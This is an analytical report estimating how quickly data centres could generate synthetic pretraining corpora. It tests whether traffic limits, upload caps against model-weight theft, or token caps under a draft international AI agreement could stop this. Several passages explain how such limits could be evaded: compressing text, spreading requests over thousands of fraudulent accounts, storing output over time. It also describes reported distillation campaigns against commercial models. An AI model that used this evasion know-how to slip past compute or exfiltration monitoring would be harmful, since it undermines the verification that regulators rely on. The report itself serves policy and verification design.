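Rephrasing human-written text can make it easier to learn from, but most of the facts and arguments still come from the source. A generator can instead attempt problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a software bug with tests that the fix must pass. The check shows which attempts worked, which is information the generator lacked. A model trained on the successes may then solve problems more reliably than the generator did. The loop between inference and training that Ord describes uses this kind of verified data.

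*daVinci-Agency* (2026) gives a small example of that improvement. It trained the Chinese model GLM-4.6 on the model's own transcripts of long tasks, with no stronger teacher to copy. Training on only the transcripts that passed the filter raised the model's average score from 0.405 to 0.421, while training on unfiltered transcripts lowered it to 0.205. Sloppy maths did no visible harm in FinePhrase, but this drop shows that a maker cannot raise y for transcripts simply by leaving the filter out.

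*Marathoner* (2026) illustrates how much output filtering for quality can discard. The Chinese model Kimi K3 worked through 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs, which let a model run commands and edit files. If it made one attempt per task in each program, it made 159,000 attempts, of which 40,820 (26%) passed all the tests. If each attempt takes 40,000 output tokens, keeping only the passing attempts means generating about 156,000 tokens for every 40,000 kept.

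Failures also tend to be longer than successes. If p is the share of attempts that succeed and a failed attempt is L times as long as a successful one, the yield is

y = p / (p + (1 − p) × L)

With p at 0.26 and failures half as long again as successes, y falls from 0.26 to 0.19. Makers often try each task several times to cover more of the hard ones, then keep one success per task. For k attempts of equal length, with the same chance p each time, that gives

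y = (1 − (1 − p)^k) / k

At p = 0.3, one attempt per task gives a yield y of 0.30 solved tasks per attempt. Four attempts per task solve 76% of the tasks instead of 30%, but y drops to 0.19. In practice the extra attempts help less, because the generator cannot solve some tasks. If it never solves half of the tasks and solves the rest 60% of the time, the average success rate is still 0.3, but four attempts solve only 49% of the tasks and y is 0.12. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports this limit in an experiment where four passes over a set of programming tasks added data only for the tasks that the generator solved at least once.

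A correct answer may not be worth keeping. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two models attempt 27,661 software problems between 3 and 12 times each, and 52,845 attempts passed the tests. The researchers then dropped very long transcripts, transcripts with malformed commands, and every problem that the models had always solved, since those problems would teach little. They also used none of the 17,901 passing attempts from one of the four problem sets. That left 12,567 transcripts, or 24% of those that passed. At 3 to 12 attempts per problem, the models made between about 83,000 and 332,000 attempts, so the researchers kept between 4% and 15% of them.

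Yields can be higher where the tasks are easier or the check is looser. In *Simulate to Generalize* (2026), a model generated 32,009 tasks for agents that use software tools, and another model acting as judge kept 10,509. An agent attempted those, and a judge accepted 6,265 transcripts. About 20% of the generated tasks therefore led to an accepted transcript, but the token yield is higher because a task description is much shorter than a transcript. If a description takes 200 tokens and a transcript 5,000, the pipeline generates about 59 million tokens and keeps 33 million, so y is about 0.55.

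Makers may also be able to use parts of failed runs. SWE-smith, an earlier collection of programming transcripts, discarded about 61% of its runs. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 20 transcripts and found that at most 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes. In its method, a model marks the bad steps so that training can skip them. This worked better than the usual practice of discarding whole failed runs. If the method recovered three-quarters of every failed run, SWE-smith's yield would rise from 0.39 to about 0.85. That estimate relies on only 20 transcripts, but it shows that low yields partly reflect current practice.

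Verified datasets are still small by pretraining standards. Song and colleagues excluded transcripts above 80,000 tokens, so their dataset has at most about a billion tokens, a thousandth of the smallest target. Reasoning text exists in larger amounts. According to Hugging Face, the Chinese company Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of it for a later stage of training its GLM-4.5 models. A trillion tokens of verified agent transcripts would require tens of millions of successful transcripts, and so far more tasks with reliable tests than any of these projects had.

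### Values for the estimate

The calculations that follow use separate values of y for the two kinds of data.

| Kind of text | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased web text | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Checked solutions and transcripts | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

For rephrased text, the low value comes from REWIRE, and the high value allows for a few broken documents in a project like FinePhrase. The middle value is a judgement that combines the 0.8 from length filtering with an assumed loss of about a tenth to near-duplicates. A producer who cared only about volume could easily exceed it. The same values can be applied to text written from scratch, but that text is likely to be more repetitive and worth less per token.

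For checked data, the low value is based on SWE-Master and the middle value is based on Marathoner, with an allowance for failed attempts being longer. The high value suits short tasks that the generator usually gets right. At the middle values, a facility has to generate 1.4 tokens for each usable token of rephrased text and 5 for each usable token of checked data.

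## Calculating the time to a corpus, with worked cases

At middle values for throughput, utilization and yield, a facility with 10,000 accelerators would take about six days to generate 15 trillion usable tokens, the size of Llama 3.1's training corpus. A facility a tenth as large would take two months. The model that generates the text matters almost as much as the number of accelerators, and with a slow model the larger facility can take more than three months.

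### Days needed by fleet, speed and target

The table uses the low, middle and high throughputs of 300, 5,000 and 15,000 output tokens per second per accelerator. Utilization is 0.8, for a facility devoted to generation, and yield is 0.7, the middle value for rephrased web text.

| Accelerators | Throughput | Days for 1 trillion tokens | Days for 15 trillion | Days for 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
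| 1,000 | Low | 69 | 1,030 | 2,480 |
| 1,000 | Middle | 4.1 | 62 | 149 |
| 1,000 | High | 1.4 | 21 | 50 |
| 10,000 | Low | 6.9 | 103 | 248 |
| 10,000 | Middle | 0.41 | 6.2 | 15 |
| 10,000 | High | 0.14 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | Low | 0.69 | 10 | 25 |
| 100,000 | Middle | 0.04 | 0.62 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | High | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | Low | 0.07 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | Middle | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
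| 1,000,000 | High | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Entries of less than about a tenth of a day mean only that generation speed would not be the obstacle. Hugging Face found that starting the software on a server can take several minutes, and that restarts in the FinePhrase project sometimes wasted hours of a worker's time. A real project would also have to deliver the source documents and store the output.

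The times in the table can be multiplied by a constant to fit other assumptions. A facility that generates only in idle hours (a utilization of 0.2) needs four times as long. Checked solutions and transcripts, with a middle yield of 0.2, take 3.5 times as long, if the maker can find enough tasks. A corpus that is 45% synthetic, like K2-Horizon's, takes 45% of the time. At the middle rate, 10,000 accelerators could therefore generate the synthetic part of a 15-trillion-token corpus in under three days.

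### Four worked cases

The next table applies the formula to four facilities. Each column multiplies accelerators, throughput and utilization to get tokens per second, then multiplies by 86,400 to get tokens per day. The last two rows divide 15 trillion tokens by the daily output, first with every token kept and then with 30% kept.

| | 10,000 GB300s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 GB300s, spare capacity | 16 H100s |
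|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | SmolLM2 1.7B |
| Tokens per second per chip | 9,000 | 316 | 9,000 | 9,200 |
| Utilization | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Tokens per second, whole fleet | 45 million | 3.16 million | 180 million | 147,200 |
| Tokens per day | 3.9 trillion | 273 billion | 15.6 trillion | 12.7 billion |
| Days for 15 trillion, yield 1 | 3.9 | 55 | 0.96 | 1,180 |
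| Days for 15 trillion, yield 0.3 | 13 | 183 | 3.2 | 3,930 |

**10,000 GB300s at half utilization.** The per-chip rate is slightly below the 9,360 tokens per second that Nebius measured on a rack of 72 chips. Even if the facility gave half its capacity to customers and discarded 70% of its output, it would finish the corpus in under two weeks.

**10,000 H100s with a large generator.** Nguyen and colleagues reported that generating 100 billion tokens for the REWIRE dataset took about 88,000 H100-hours. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take 13.2 million H100-hours. 10,000 chips supply 240,000 H100-hours a day, so the job would take 55 days before accounting for yield. At REWIRE's own yield of 0.11, it would take about 500 days. Utilization is set to 1 because the rate comes from the project's GPU-hours, which should already include lost time.

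Running gpt-oss-120B at Hugging Face's benchmark rate and a utilization of 0.8, the same 10,000 chips would generate 15 trillion unfiltered tokens in 3.6 days.

**100,000 GB300s using a fifth of their capacity.** This fleet has about a quarter of the computing capacity of the Stargate site at Abilene. With 80% of its capacity reserved for customers and maintenance, it could still generate more than 10 trillion output tokens a day, the central estimate for all of Google's services. At a yield of 0.7, it would produce 15 trillion usable tokens in 33 hours.

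**16 H100s with a very small generator.** A cluster of 16 H100s is the largest that the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves outside declared facilities. At the benchmark rate Niklaus and colleagues give for FinePhrase, it would generate about 4.6 trillion tokens a year, or about 2 trillion if it lost as much time as the FinePhrase run did.

That output is much greater than in the opening example, where 16 accelerators needed 79 years to generate 10 trillion tokens. The example assumed 1,000 tokens per second per accelerator, then halved the output twice, once for utilization and once for yield. At FinePhrase's rate without those discounts, 10 trillion tokens would take a little over two years. Using a better generator does not change this much, because gpt-oss-120B at Hugging Face's rate would generate 3.1 trillion tokens a year on the same chips. A single small cluster therefore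 needs years for a full corpus but only a few months for the 1-trillion-token supplement.

### Which input matters most

The sensitivity analysis starts from 10,000 accelerators, the middle throughput and a target of 15 trillion tokens, which together give a generation time of 6.2 days. Each row varies one input across its range and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Range | Longest time (days) | Shortest time (days) | Ratio |
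|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 62 | 0.06 | 1,000 |
| Throughput | 300 to 15,000 | 103 | 2.1 | 50 |
| Target | 1 to 36 trillion | 15 | 0.41 | 36 |
| Yield, checked data | 0.05 to 0.6 | 87 | 7.2 | 12 |
| Yield, rephrased text | 0.1 to 0.95 | 43 | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| Utilization | 0.2 to 0.8 | 25 | 6.2 | 4 |

The number of accelerators has the largest effect on the time, but inspectors would know that number from the register. The target depends on what kind of corpus the analyst is worried about. For a known facility and a chosen target, throughput is the largest uncertainty.

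Most of the range in throughput comes from the choice of generator model. On H100s, switching from REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter model to gpt-oss-120B raises the rate about 19-fold, while moving gpt-oss-120B from H100s to GB300s raises it only about 2.4-fold. An inspector can therefore narrow the estimate more by learning which model the facility is running than by learning which chips it has.

Multiplying the ranges for throughput, rephrased yield and utilization gives a spread of 1,900 between the slowest and fastest estimates. That assumes every input is at its worst or best value at once. If the inputs vary independently, a common approximation combines the spreads through their logarithms:

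log S = √[(log S_r)² + (log S_y)² + (log S_u)²]

Here S_r, S_y and S_u are the ratios for throughput, yield and utilization, and S is the combined ratio. With values of 50, 9.5 and 4, S is about 110. Measuring only throughput removes the first term and cuts S to about 14. Measuring only yield would cut S to about 65, and measuring only utilization would cut it to about 90.

However, the inputs are not fully independent. REWIRE used a large generator and filtered its output heavily, so both its throughput and its yield were low. A project aiming for volume would use a smaller generator and filter less. A few complete projects, like the four cases above, therefore give a more realistic range than a mix of extreme values from different projects.

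### Reading the source text

A rephrasing project also has to read its source documents, and the time this takes depends on how much it reads for each token it writes. If the chips did nothing but write, they would have some rate r_w. If they did nothing but read, they would have a rate r_i. For a project that reads a tokens for each token it writes, the output rate is

r = 1 / (1/r_w + a/r_i)

*Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) shows how such a calculation works in practice. Its makers rewrote 20.8 million samples in jobs that each used four H100s. They put the speed of a job at about 2,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens per second. An average sample had 836 input tokens and 1,819 output tokens, so it took

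836/2,000 + 1,819/3,000 = 1.02 seconds

and the whole dataset took an estimated 23,703 H100-hours. Reading accounts for 41% of that time. The output rate per H100 is about 440 tokens per second, compared with 750 if the analyst counted only the writing.

This estimate may be too high. Servers usually read some requests while writing answers to others, and software often reports the reading and writing speeds for the same period. The quoted speeds have a ratio of two to three, almost exactly the ratio of input to output in an earlier step of the same project, where a model scored the samples. If the speeds describe simultaneous work, adding the two times counts some of the time twice, and the output rate alone gives about 14,000 H100-hours.

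DeepSeek's published figures for one day of service are a better basis for estimating a large facility's speed, because DeepSeek used separate servers to read input and generate output. Excluding cached input, each GPU used for reading processed about 4,000 tokens per second, and each GPU used for generation produced 1,850. Reading a token therefore took about 46% as much GPU time as generating one.

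This affects the two GB300 cases. The DeepSeek-R1 test behind their rate has only 0.21 input tokens per output token, while FinePhrase's generator read 2.9. If reading and writing speeds have the same ratio on a GB300 as in DeepSeek's service, the time per output token rises by

(1 + 0.46 × 2.9) / (1 + 0.46 × 0.21) ≈ 2.1

The first case then takes 8.2 days instead of 3.9, and the spare-capacity case takes about two days instead of one. Longer outputs would reduce the penalty. Nguyen and colleagues report that their high-quality web pages averaged 1,451 tokens and their selected rewrites 719, a ratio of about two to one before counting the discarded reasoning.

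The other two cases do not need this correction. REWIRE's GPU-hours and Hugging Face's benchmark both come from rephrasing web pages, so their rates already include the time spent reading the source pages. The middle throughput in the results table also allows for longer prompts than those in the DeepSeek-R1 test.

### Generation time and training time

For models of the same size, training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generation, so training on a corpus might seem certain to take longer than writing it. But decode wastes much more of a chip's arithmetic capacity than training does. NVIDIA reports training DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s at 1,648 trillion FLOP per second per chip. With 37 billion active parameters, that corresponds to

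1,648 × 10^12 / (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 7,400 tokens per second

The same kind of chip generates about 9,360 tokens per second with DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture. Training on a token therefore takes only about a quarter longer than generating one. If 30% of the generated tokens are discarded, generating the corpus takes slightly longer than training on it.

For other pairs of models, and for a single pass over a wholly synthetic corpus, the ratio is

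generation time / training time = (N_g × h_t) / (3 × N_t × h_g × y)

N_g and N_t are the active parameter counts of the generator and the model being trained. h_g and h_t are the shares of peak arithmetic that the chips achieve in generation and training, with h_g counting only output tokens. The ratio assumes that both steps use the same fleet at the same utilization. Training on the corpus for several epochs divides the ratio by the number of epochs.

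In real projects, generation has taken more compute than training when the generator was large or the trained model small. *Apertus* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens at a Swiss supercomputing centre. The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours on chips of the H100's generation, and the developers estimate that repeating it would take about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours with overheads. Generating 15 trillion tokens with REWIRE's generator, which is the same size, would take 13.2 million GPU-hours. Ending up with 15 trillion usable tokens at REWIRE's yield would take about 120 million.

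*It's All Training* (2026) covers a much smaller project, the SYNTH dataset of almost 80 billion tokens. Its makers spent 10,804 H100-hours on generation and 4,936 on training. The models they trained have at most about 1 billion active parameters, while the model that wrote the questions has 12 billion. Niklaus and colleagues list only 4,000 GPU-hours for SYNTH, which implies an average of 5,600 tokens per second per chip. With 10,804 hours, the average is about 2,100.

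A training cap further increases generation's share of the total time, because it limits the length of training but not of generation. At NVIDIA's rate, 10,000 GB300s would reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours. A smaller model might train less efficiently than DeepSeek-V3, but the run would still probably take only a day or two. Generating 15 trillion tokens on the same fleet would take 6.2 days at the middle rate and 2.1 at the high one, so generation would take longer than training.

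Very small generators are the exception. On H100s, SmolLM2 1.7B could write 15 trillion tokens in about 450,000 GPU-hours at its benchmark rate, while a training run at the ceiling would take about 890,000 GPU-hours at the arithmetic rate the Apertus developers achieved.

Generating text is also easier to spread over many chips than training, because training chips have to exchange results constantly. NVIDIA's training scaling test stopped at 1,024 GPUs, where each chip kept 98.5% of its speed. Arcee trained Trinity Large on one cluster of 2,048 B300s, while DatologyAI generated the synthetic text with software that could combine different clusters and types of GPU. A cluster the size of Trinity's could have generated those 8 trillion tokens in about 11 days at the middle rate and a utilization of 0.8, before any filtering.

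A developer also has to generate the corpus only once. Nguyen and colleagues defend REWIRE's heavy use of compute on the grounds that the same text can train several models, for several epochs each. Under a cap that allows many small training runs, one corpus could supply all of them.

### If throughput per chip doubles

Doubling throughput halves each of the times in the results table and the number of chips needed to meet a deadline. The next table shows both effects for 15 trillion tokens, using the draft's 90-day interval between chip registers as the deadline.

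| Throughput | Days with 10,000 chips | Days after doubling | Chips needed for 90 days | Chips after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 103 | 52 | 11,500 | 5,700 |
| Middle | 6.2 | 3.1 | 690 | 340 |
| High | 2.1 | 1.0 | 230 | 115 |

A doubling of throughput is plausible. In the September 2025 round of MLPerf, NVIDIA reported 4,024 tokens per second per GB200 for DeepSeek-R1 in the offline scenario. A year later, better software and tuning had raised the figure by 80%, to about 7,300 on the same type of chip. In the server scenario, NVIDIA reports a 2.7-fold gain for the GB300 in six months.

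These gains may not continue at the same pace. The GB300's offline rate hardly changed between April and September 2026, so the next increase in that rate may have to come from new hardware. For offline work with DeepSeek-R1, Vera Rubin has 1.75 times the GB300's throughput, which would reduce the first case from 3.9 days to 2.2. NVIDIA advertises up to 3.7 times, but that figure matches the result for a model that reads images, under a tight time limit.

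Training is getting faster too. NVIDIA credits software with a 1.5-fold increase in DeepSeek-V3's training speed on GB300s over six months. If generation and training speed up equally, generation remains the bottleneck wherever it was before, but the whole process takes less time. An analyst who set a safe facility size from the middle row of the table would have to halve that size each time speeds doubled.

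## Testing limits on output volume

A large facility can generate a pretraining-scale corpus within days, so negotiators who wanted to prevent that would have to limit how much text it produces or sends out. Holding a facility below 15 trillion tokens a year would restrict it to roughly the output of 53 GB300s. Researchers have proposed limits on network traffic to stop distributed training and model theft, but most are so loose that a corpus could leave the facility in days or weeks.

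### From tokens to bytes

Network equipment counts bytes, so a limit on traffic requires converting tokens to bytes. Software stores a token as a number that identifies an entry in the model's vocabulary. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 entries, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, allow 17 bits per token (2^17 is about 131,000). Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, assume slight compression and use two bytes, or 16 bits. At two bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 30 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard drive.

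Text can be compressed much further if both ends of a link run the same small language model, because the sender then only has to transmit what the model fails to predict. An experiment by Fabien Roger, included in Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), got below one bit per token this way. The models in that experiment always chose the most likely next token, which makes text easier to predict, so a varied corpus would probably compress less.

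| Corpus (tokens) | Plain English text | Two bytes per token | One bit per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 4.7 terabytes | 2 terabytes | 0.13 terabytes |
| 15 trillion | 71 terabytes | 30 terabytes | 1.9 terabytes |
| 36 trillion | 170 terabytes | 72 terabytes | 4.5 terabytes |

The calculations below use two bytes. A limit written in bytes could let through several times as much text as they suggest.

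### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

The most developed proposal divides a data centre into nodes, small groups of chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to everything outside. It relies on a difference in the traffic that training and inference send outside a node. In ordinary large-scale training, many nodes each hold a copy of the model and process their own share of the text. After every step they exchange gradients, the corrections calculated for each parameter. Inference produces no gradients, so a node's outside traffic consists of prompts and replies.

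Scher and Thiergart work through an example with Llama 3.1 405B on nodes of 128 H100s. The gradients take up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and a training step lasts 6.2 seconds, so each node has to send and receive

810 gigabytes / 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second

During inference, the same node can read at most about 40,000 tokens per second, which is 85 kilobytes per second at 17 bits per token. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

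Some training methods need far less communication than this because nodes can train separately for many steps before sharing results, and can compress what they share. Scher and Thiergart assume a hundredfold saving from each technique, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction. This is just above what inference needs in their example, and it would make the prohibited training run take about 100 times as long. They present the figure as an illustration and expect that setting real limits will require detailed work with developers.

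Loading Llama 3.1 405B through such a link would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that opens a fast connection perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors could use visits and cameras to check the switch and cabling without seeing the operator's code or data.

### The prototype of July 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small working version. They connected two servers, each with two NVIDIA A100s (the generation before the H100), and recorded the traffic between them. Training an 8-billion-parameter model produced traffic averaging about 1 gigabyte per second in one comparison and 2 to 3 gigabytes per second in another. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, roughly 1/100,000 of the lower training figure.

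The tests also covered DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers work separately and share results only every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which the monitoring software detected. Among the permitted uses, image generation came closest to the limit, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second when producing one image every two seconds.

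Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest 1 to 10 megabits per second as a reasonable threshold between inference and distributed training. If the equipment enforces a hard limit, they suggest 1 megabyte (8 megabits) per second. They estimate that a node of 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 at 10,000 tokens per second per GPU would need about 1.4 megabytes (11 megabits) per second, so even a 10-megabit limit would slow it slightly.

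The test used four GPUs and relied on monitoring software that a dishonest operator could alter. Its text workload was light, at one request every two seconds, which widens the measured gap between training and inference. But the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 on a busy 72-GPU node gives a similar ratio, about 100,000, so the basic difference appears to hold for ordinary pretraining. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether the limits would also stop methods that exchange less data, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts and learns from their scores.

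### How much text gets through

At two bytes per token, a limit of 1 megabit per second lets each node send

125,000 / 2 = 62,500 tokens per second

A facility with 139 nodes of 72 chips has almost exactly 10,000 accelerators. If each node sent out 62,500 tokens per second, the facility could send out 15 trillion tokens in 20 days. The next table gives the time under looser limits and compares those limits with the rate at which a rack of 72 GB300s can run DeepSeek-R1. The second row uses the prototype's alarm threshold of 2 gigabytes in an hour.

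| Limit per node | Tokens per second per node | Days for 139 nodes to send 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 62,500 | 20 |
| 2 gigabytes per hour | 278,000 | 4.5 |
| 1 megabyte per second | 500,000 | 2.5 |
| 10 megabits per second | 625,000 | 2.0 |
| No limit, GB300s at benchmark speed | 674,000 | 1.9 |

Only the strictest limit, 1 megabit per second, slows corpus generation much. It holds each rack to about 9% of its top speed, so it would slow service to ordinary customers just as much. Scher and Thiergart based that limit on 2024 throughput. In their example, a chip generates about 60 tokens per second, while DeepSeek's decode servers averaged 1,850 per chip in early 2025. An agreement that adopted this limit today would probably have to raise it to keep services running.

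Negotiators could instead lower the limit until it restricted text. To keep the whole facility below 15 trillion tokens a year, each node could send only about 3,400 tokens, or 55 kilobits, per second, roughly the speed of a dial-up modem. At the speed DeepSeek gave its users, a rack of 72 GB300s could then serve about 160 people at once. It could hardly serve images. A node with enough bandwidth for the prototype's peak image traffic could instead send 350,000 tokens of text per second.

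### Upload limits for model weights

Another proposal limits the total data that leaves a data centre, to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. Greenblatt argues that the weights of the most capable models are very large compared with the text they generate. In one example, a future model has 100 terabytes of weights and generates a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth, or 8 × 10^14 tokens in all. If compression reached 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up about 10 terabytes, a tenth the size of the weights. The operator could then cap total uploads below the size of the weights and still deliver every book.

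Greenblatt put the chance that this could cheaply prevent theft over the network at about 25%, and that it would at least be a useful defence at about 60%. The assumed compression is optimistic, since Roger's experiment suggested that 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures. Anthropic already uses upload limits as part of its security, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin.

For the models now in wide use, the weights are far smaller than a year's output. DeepSeek-R1's weights are about 671 gigabytes. DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion tokens in a day, or 336 gigabytes at two bytes per token. At that rate, two days of output would match the size of the weights, and a year's output would be about 180 times as large. Even at one bit per token, a year's output would be 11 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt later added that the trend towards smaller models had made limiting output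 volume less compelling, although hidden reasoning partly offsets this because it does not have to leave the site.

Upload limits are even less suited to stopping the export of a synthetic corpus than to stopping weight theft. Someone who steals weights through a capped connection has to hide them among genuine replies, so compressing the replies leaves less room for the weights. A synthetic corpus consists of replies, so compression shrinks it along with the rest of the traffic. Half of a corpus is also still good training data, whereas half of a weights file is of little use.

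### Capping tokens directly

An agreement could avoid the uncertainty about compression by capping the number of tokens a facility generates. A cap of 15 trillion tokens a year allows an average of

15 trillion / 31.5 million seconds ≈ 475,000 tokens per second

At 9,000 tokens per second each, 53 GB300s, less than one rack, would use up the whole allowance. The last column of the table below compares three caps with 40 million tokens per second, the output of 10,000 accelerators at the middle throughput and a utilization of 0.8.

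| Yearly cap (tokens) | Average tokens per second | GB300s needed to reach it | Share of a 10,000-accelerator facility's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 32,000 | 3.5 | 0.08% |
| 15 trillion | 475,000 | 53 | 1.2% |
| 36 trillion | 1.1 million | 127 | 2.9% |

Popular services passed these levels some time ago. Greenblatt cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 133 billion tokens. At that rate, OpenAI would have used up a 15-trillion-token allowance in under four months. DeepSeek would have used it up in three months with about 1,800 GPUs. Google's services would now use it up in about a day and a half, based on the central estimate of their output.

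Business customers need large volumes too. Google has said that more than 375 of its cloud customers each processed over a trillion tokens in a year. Those totals include input tokens, but if only 5% was output, these customers together still received about 19 trillion tokens, more than Llama 3.1's pretraining corpus contained.

A cap that accommodated such demand would leave ample room for a corpus. The 10,000-accelerator facility generates about 1,260 trillion tokens in a year of continuous operation. At a yield of 0.7, a 15-trillion-token corpus requires generating 21 trillion tokens, or 1.7% of that output. To set a cap that met all legitimate demand but left too little for a corpus, regulators would have to predict that demand to within 2%. Demand for AI services changes by much more than that in a year. Google's total traffic, for example, rose more than sixfold in the year to May 2026.

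Even a very tight cap only delays a corpus, because text can be stored. Ten facilities that each kept to a cap of 15 trillion tokens a year could together write 15 trillion tokens in 37 days. A single facility capped at 1 trillion a year would need 15 years to write as much, and longer if some of the text were filtered out. A strict cap therefore makes most sense for an agreement with few facilities and little public use, where the lost service matters less.

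### Distillation through public interfaces

The accusations of unauthorized distillation in 2026 give some idea of how much text is useful to a developer. Developers allegedly collected answers from a competitor's model through its ordinary customer interface. The accusers usually count exchanges, each with one request and one reply, so comparing their figures with the size of a corpus requires assuming a length for each exchange.

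In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. An excerpt on Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports 28.8 million exchanges in a campaign by operators affiliated with Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June. By September, The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* had reported over 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba from May to July, and Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) had reported nearly 200 million for five campaigns, including Alibaba's.

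NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) gives a rough basis for converting these counts to tokens. The advisory refers to "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests something like 1,000 tokens per exchange. Long reasoning would raise the figure. DeepSeek-R1's replies in MLPerf average 3,880 tokens, so the table uses 4,000 as the higher value.

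| Accused company | Exchanges | Billions of tokens at 1,000 each | Billions of tokens at 4,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 3.4 | 14 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 | 52 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 29 | 115 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 151 | 604 |
| All five campaigns reported in September | 200 million | 200 | 800 |

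The two Alibaba rows overlap in time, so their totals shouldn't be added. Even the total in the last row is only 1.3 to 5.3% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. The 10,000-accelerator facility could generate that total in 1.4 to 5.6 hours, and a facility capped at 15 trillion tokens a year could do so within 20 days.

Smaller sets can be useful too. Lawfare cites a case reported by Google that involved only 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a 72-billion-parameter Alibaba model. At 4,000 tokens per example, the set would total 43 million tokens, which one GB300 could generate in about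 80 minutes.

Sources disagree about how much the larger campaigns helped. The US advisory describes distillation as the core of the accused companies' strategy, and a US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Parts of the advisory's chronology are doubtful. For example, it lists GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, sees the campaigns as another reason for them.

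These developers wanted particular skills, such as coding and using software tools, and they already had pretrained models to improve, so the campaigns provide little evidence about the value of a synthetic pretraining corpus. They suggest that a developer can try to gain valuable capabilities with a few hundred billion tokens or fewer, far less than any cap would have to allow for a public service to keep running. The draft agreement's limits on post-training might not prevent such training. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on 151 billion tokens would take about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which would require approval but would be below the 10^23 FLOP threshold for the ban.

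### Which output to count

A cap can apply to a facility, a customer or a purpose. A cap per facility is the simplest to monitor, but an owner with several sites gets several allowances. Sharing one allowance among all of an owner's sites would fix this, although customers who rent capacity from several owners could still combine the output.

A cap per customer would not restrict the many people who use little, but it would have to exceed the needs of the largest legitimate customers. If a customer that processes a trillion tokens a year receives a tenth of them as output, the cap has to be at least 100 billion output tokens a year. At that level, 150 customers could together collect 15 trillion tokens in a year. The cap would also have to cover the facility's operator, who can run the models without being a customer.

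False accounts weaken this kind of cap further. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated traffic. Split across 20,000 accounts, 15 trillion tokens a year is about 2 million tokens per account per day, little more than one continuous stream of text at DeepSeek's speed. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the accused companies also spread their requests over several providers and resellers. The agencies recommend that AI companies compare activity across platforms. A treaty body that relied on customer caps would need verified identities and shared records from every facility.

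A cap based on purpose would allow unlimited text for ordinary use and restrict text meant for training. OpenAI and Anthropic already have contractual rules of this kind, which restrict the use of their output to train competing models. Anthropic looks for violations in the pattern of requests, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A rephrasing project would be even more repetitive, since it applies a handful of instructions to hundreds of millions of documents. Someone who could read the prompts would probably notice it, but a company translating or summarizing a large archive would look much the same.

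A provider could also repurpose text it has already generated by keeping its replies to customers and later selecting training data from them, subject to its privacy rules. At the rate DeepSeek disclosed, it would generate about 61 trillion tokens of such replies a year.

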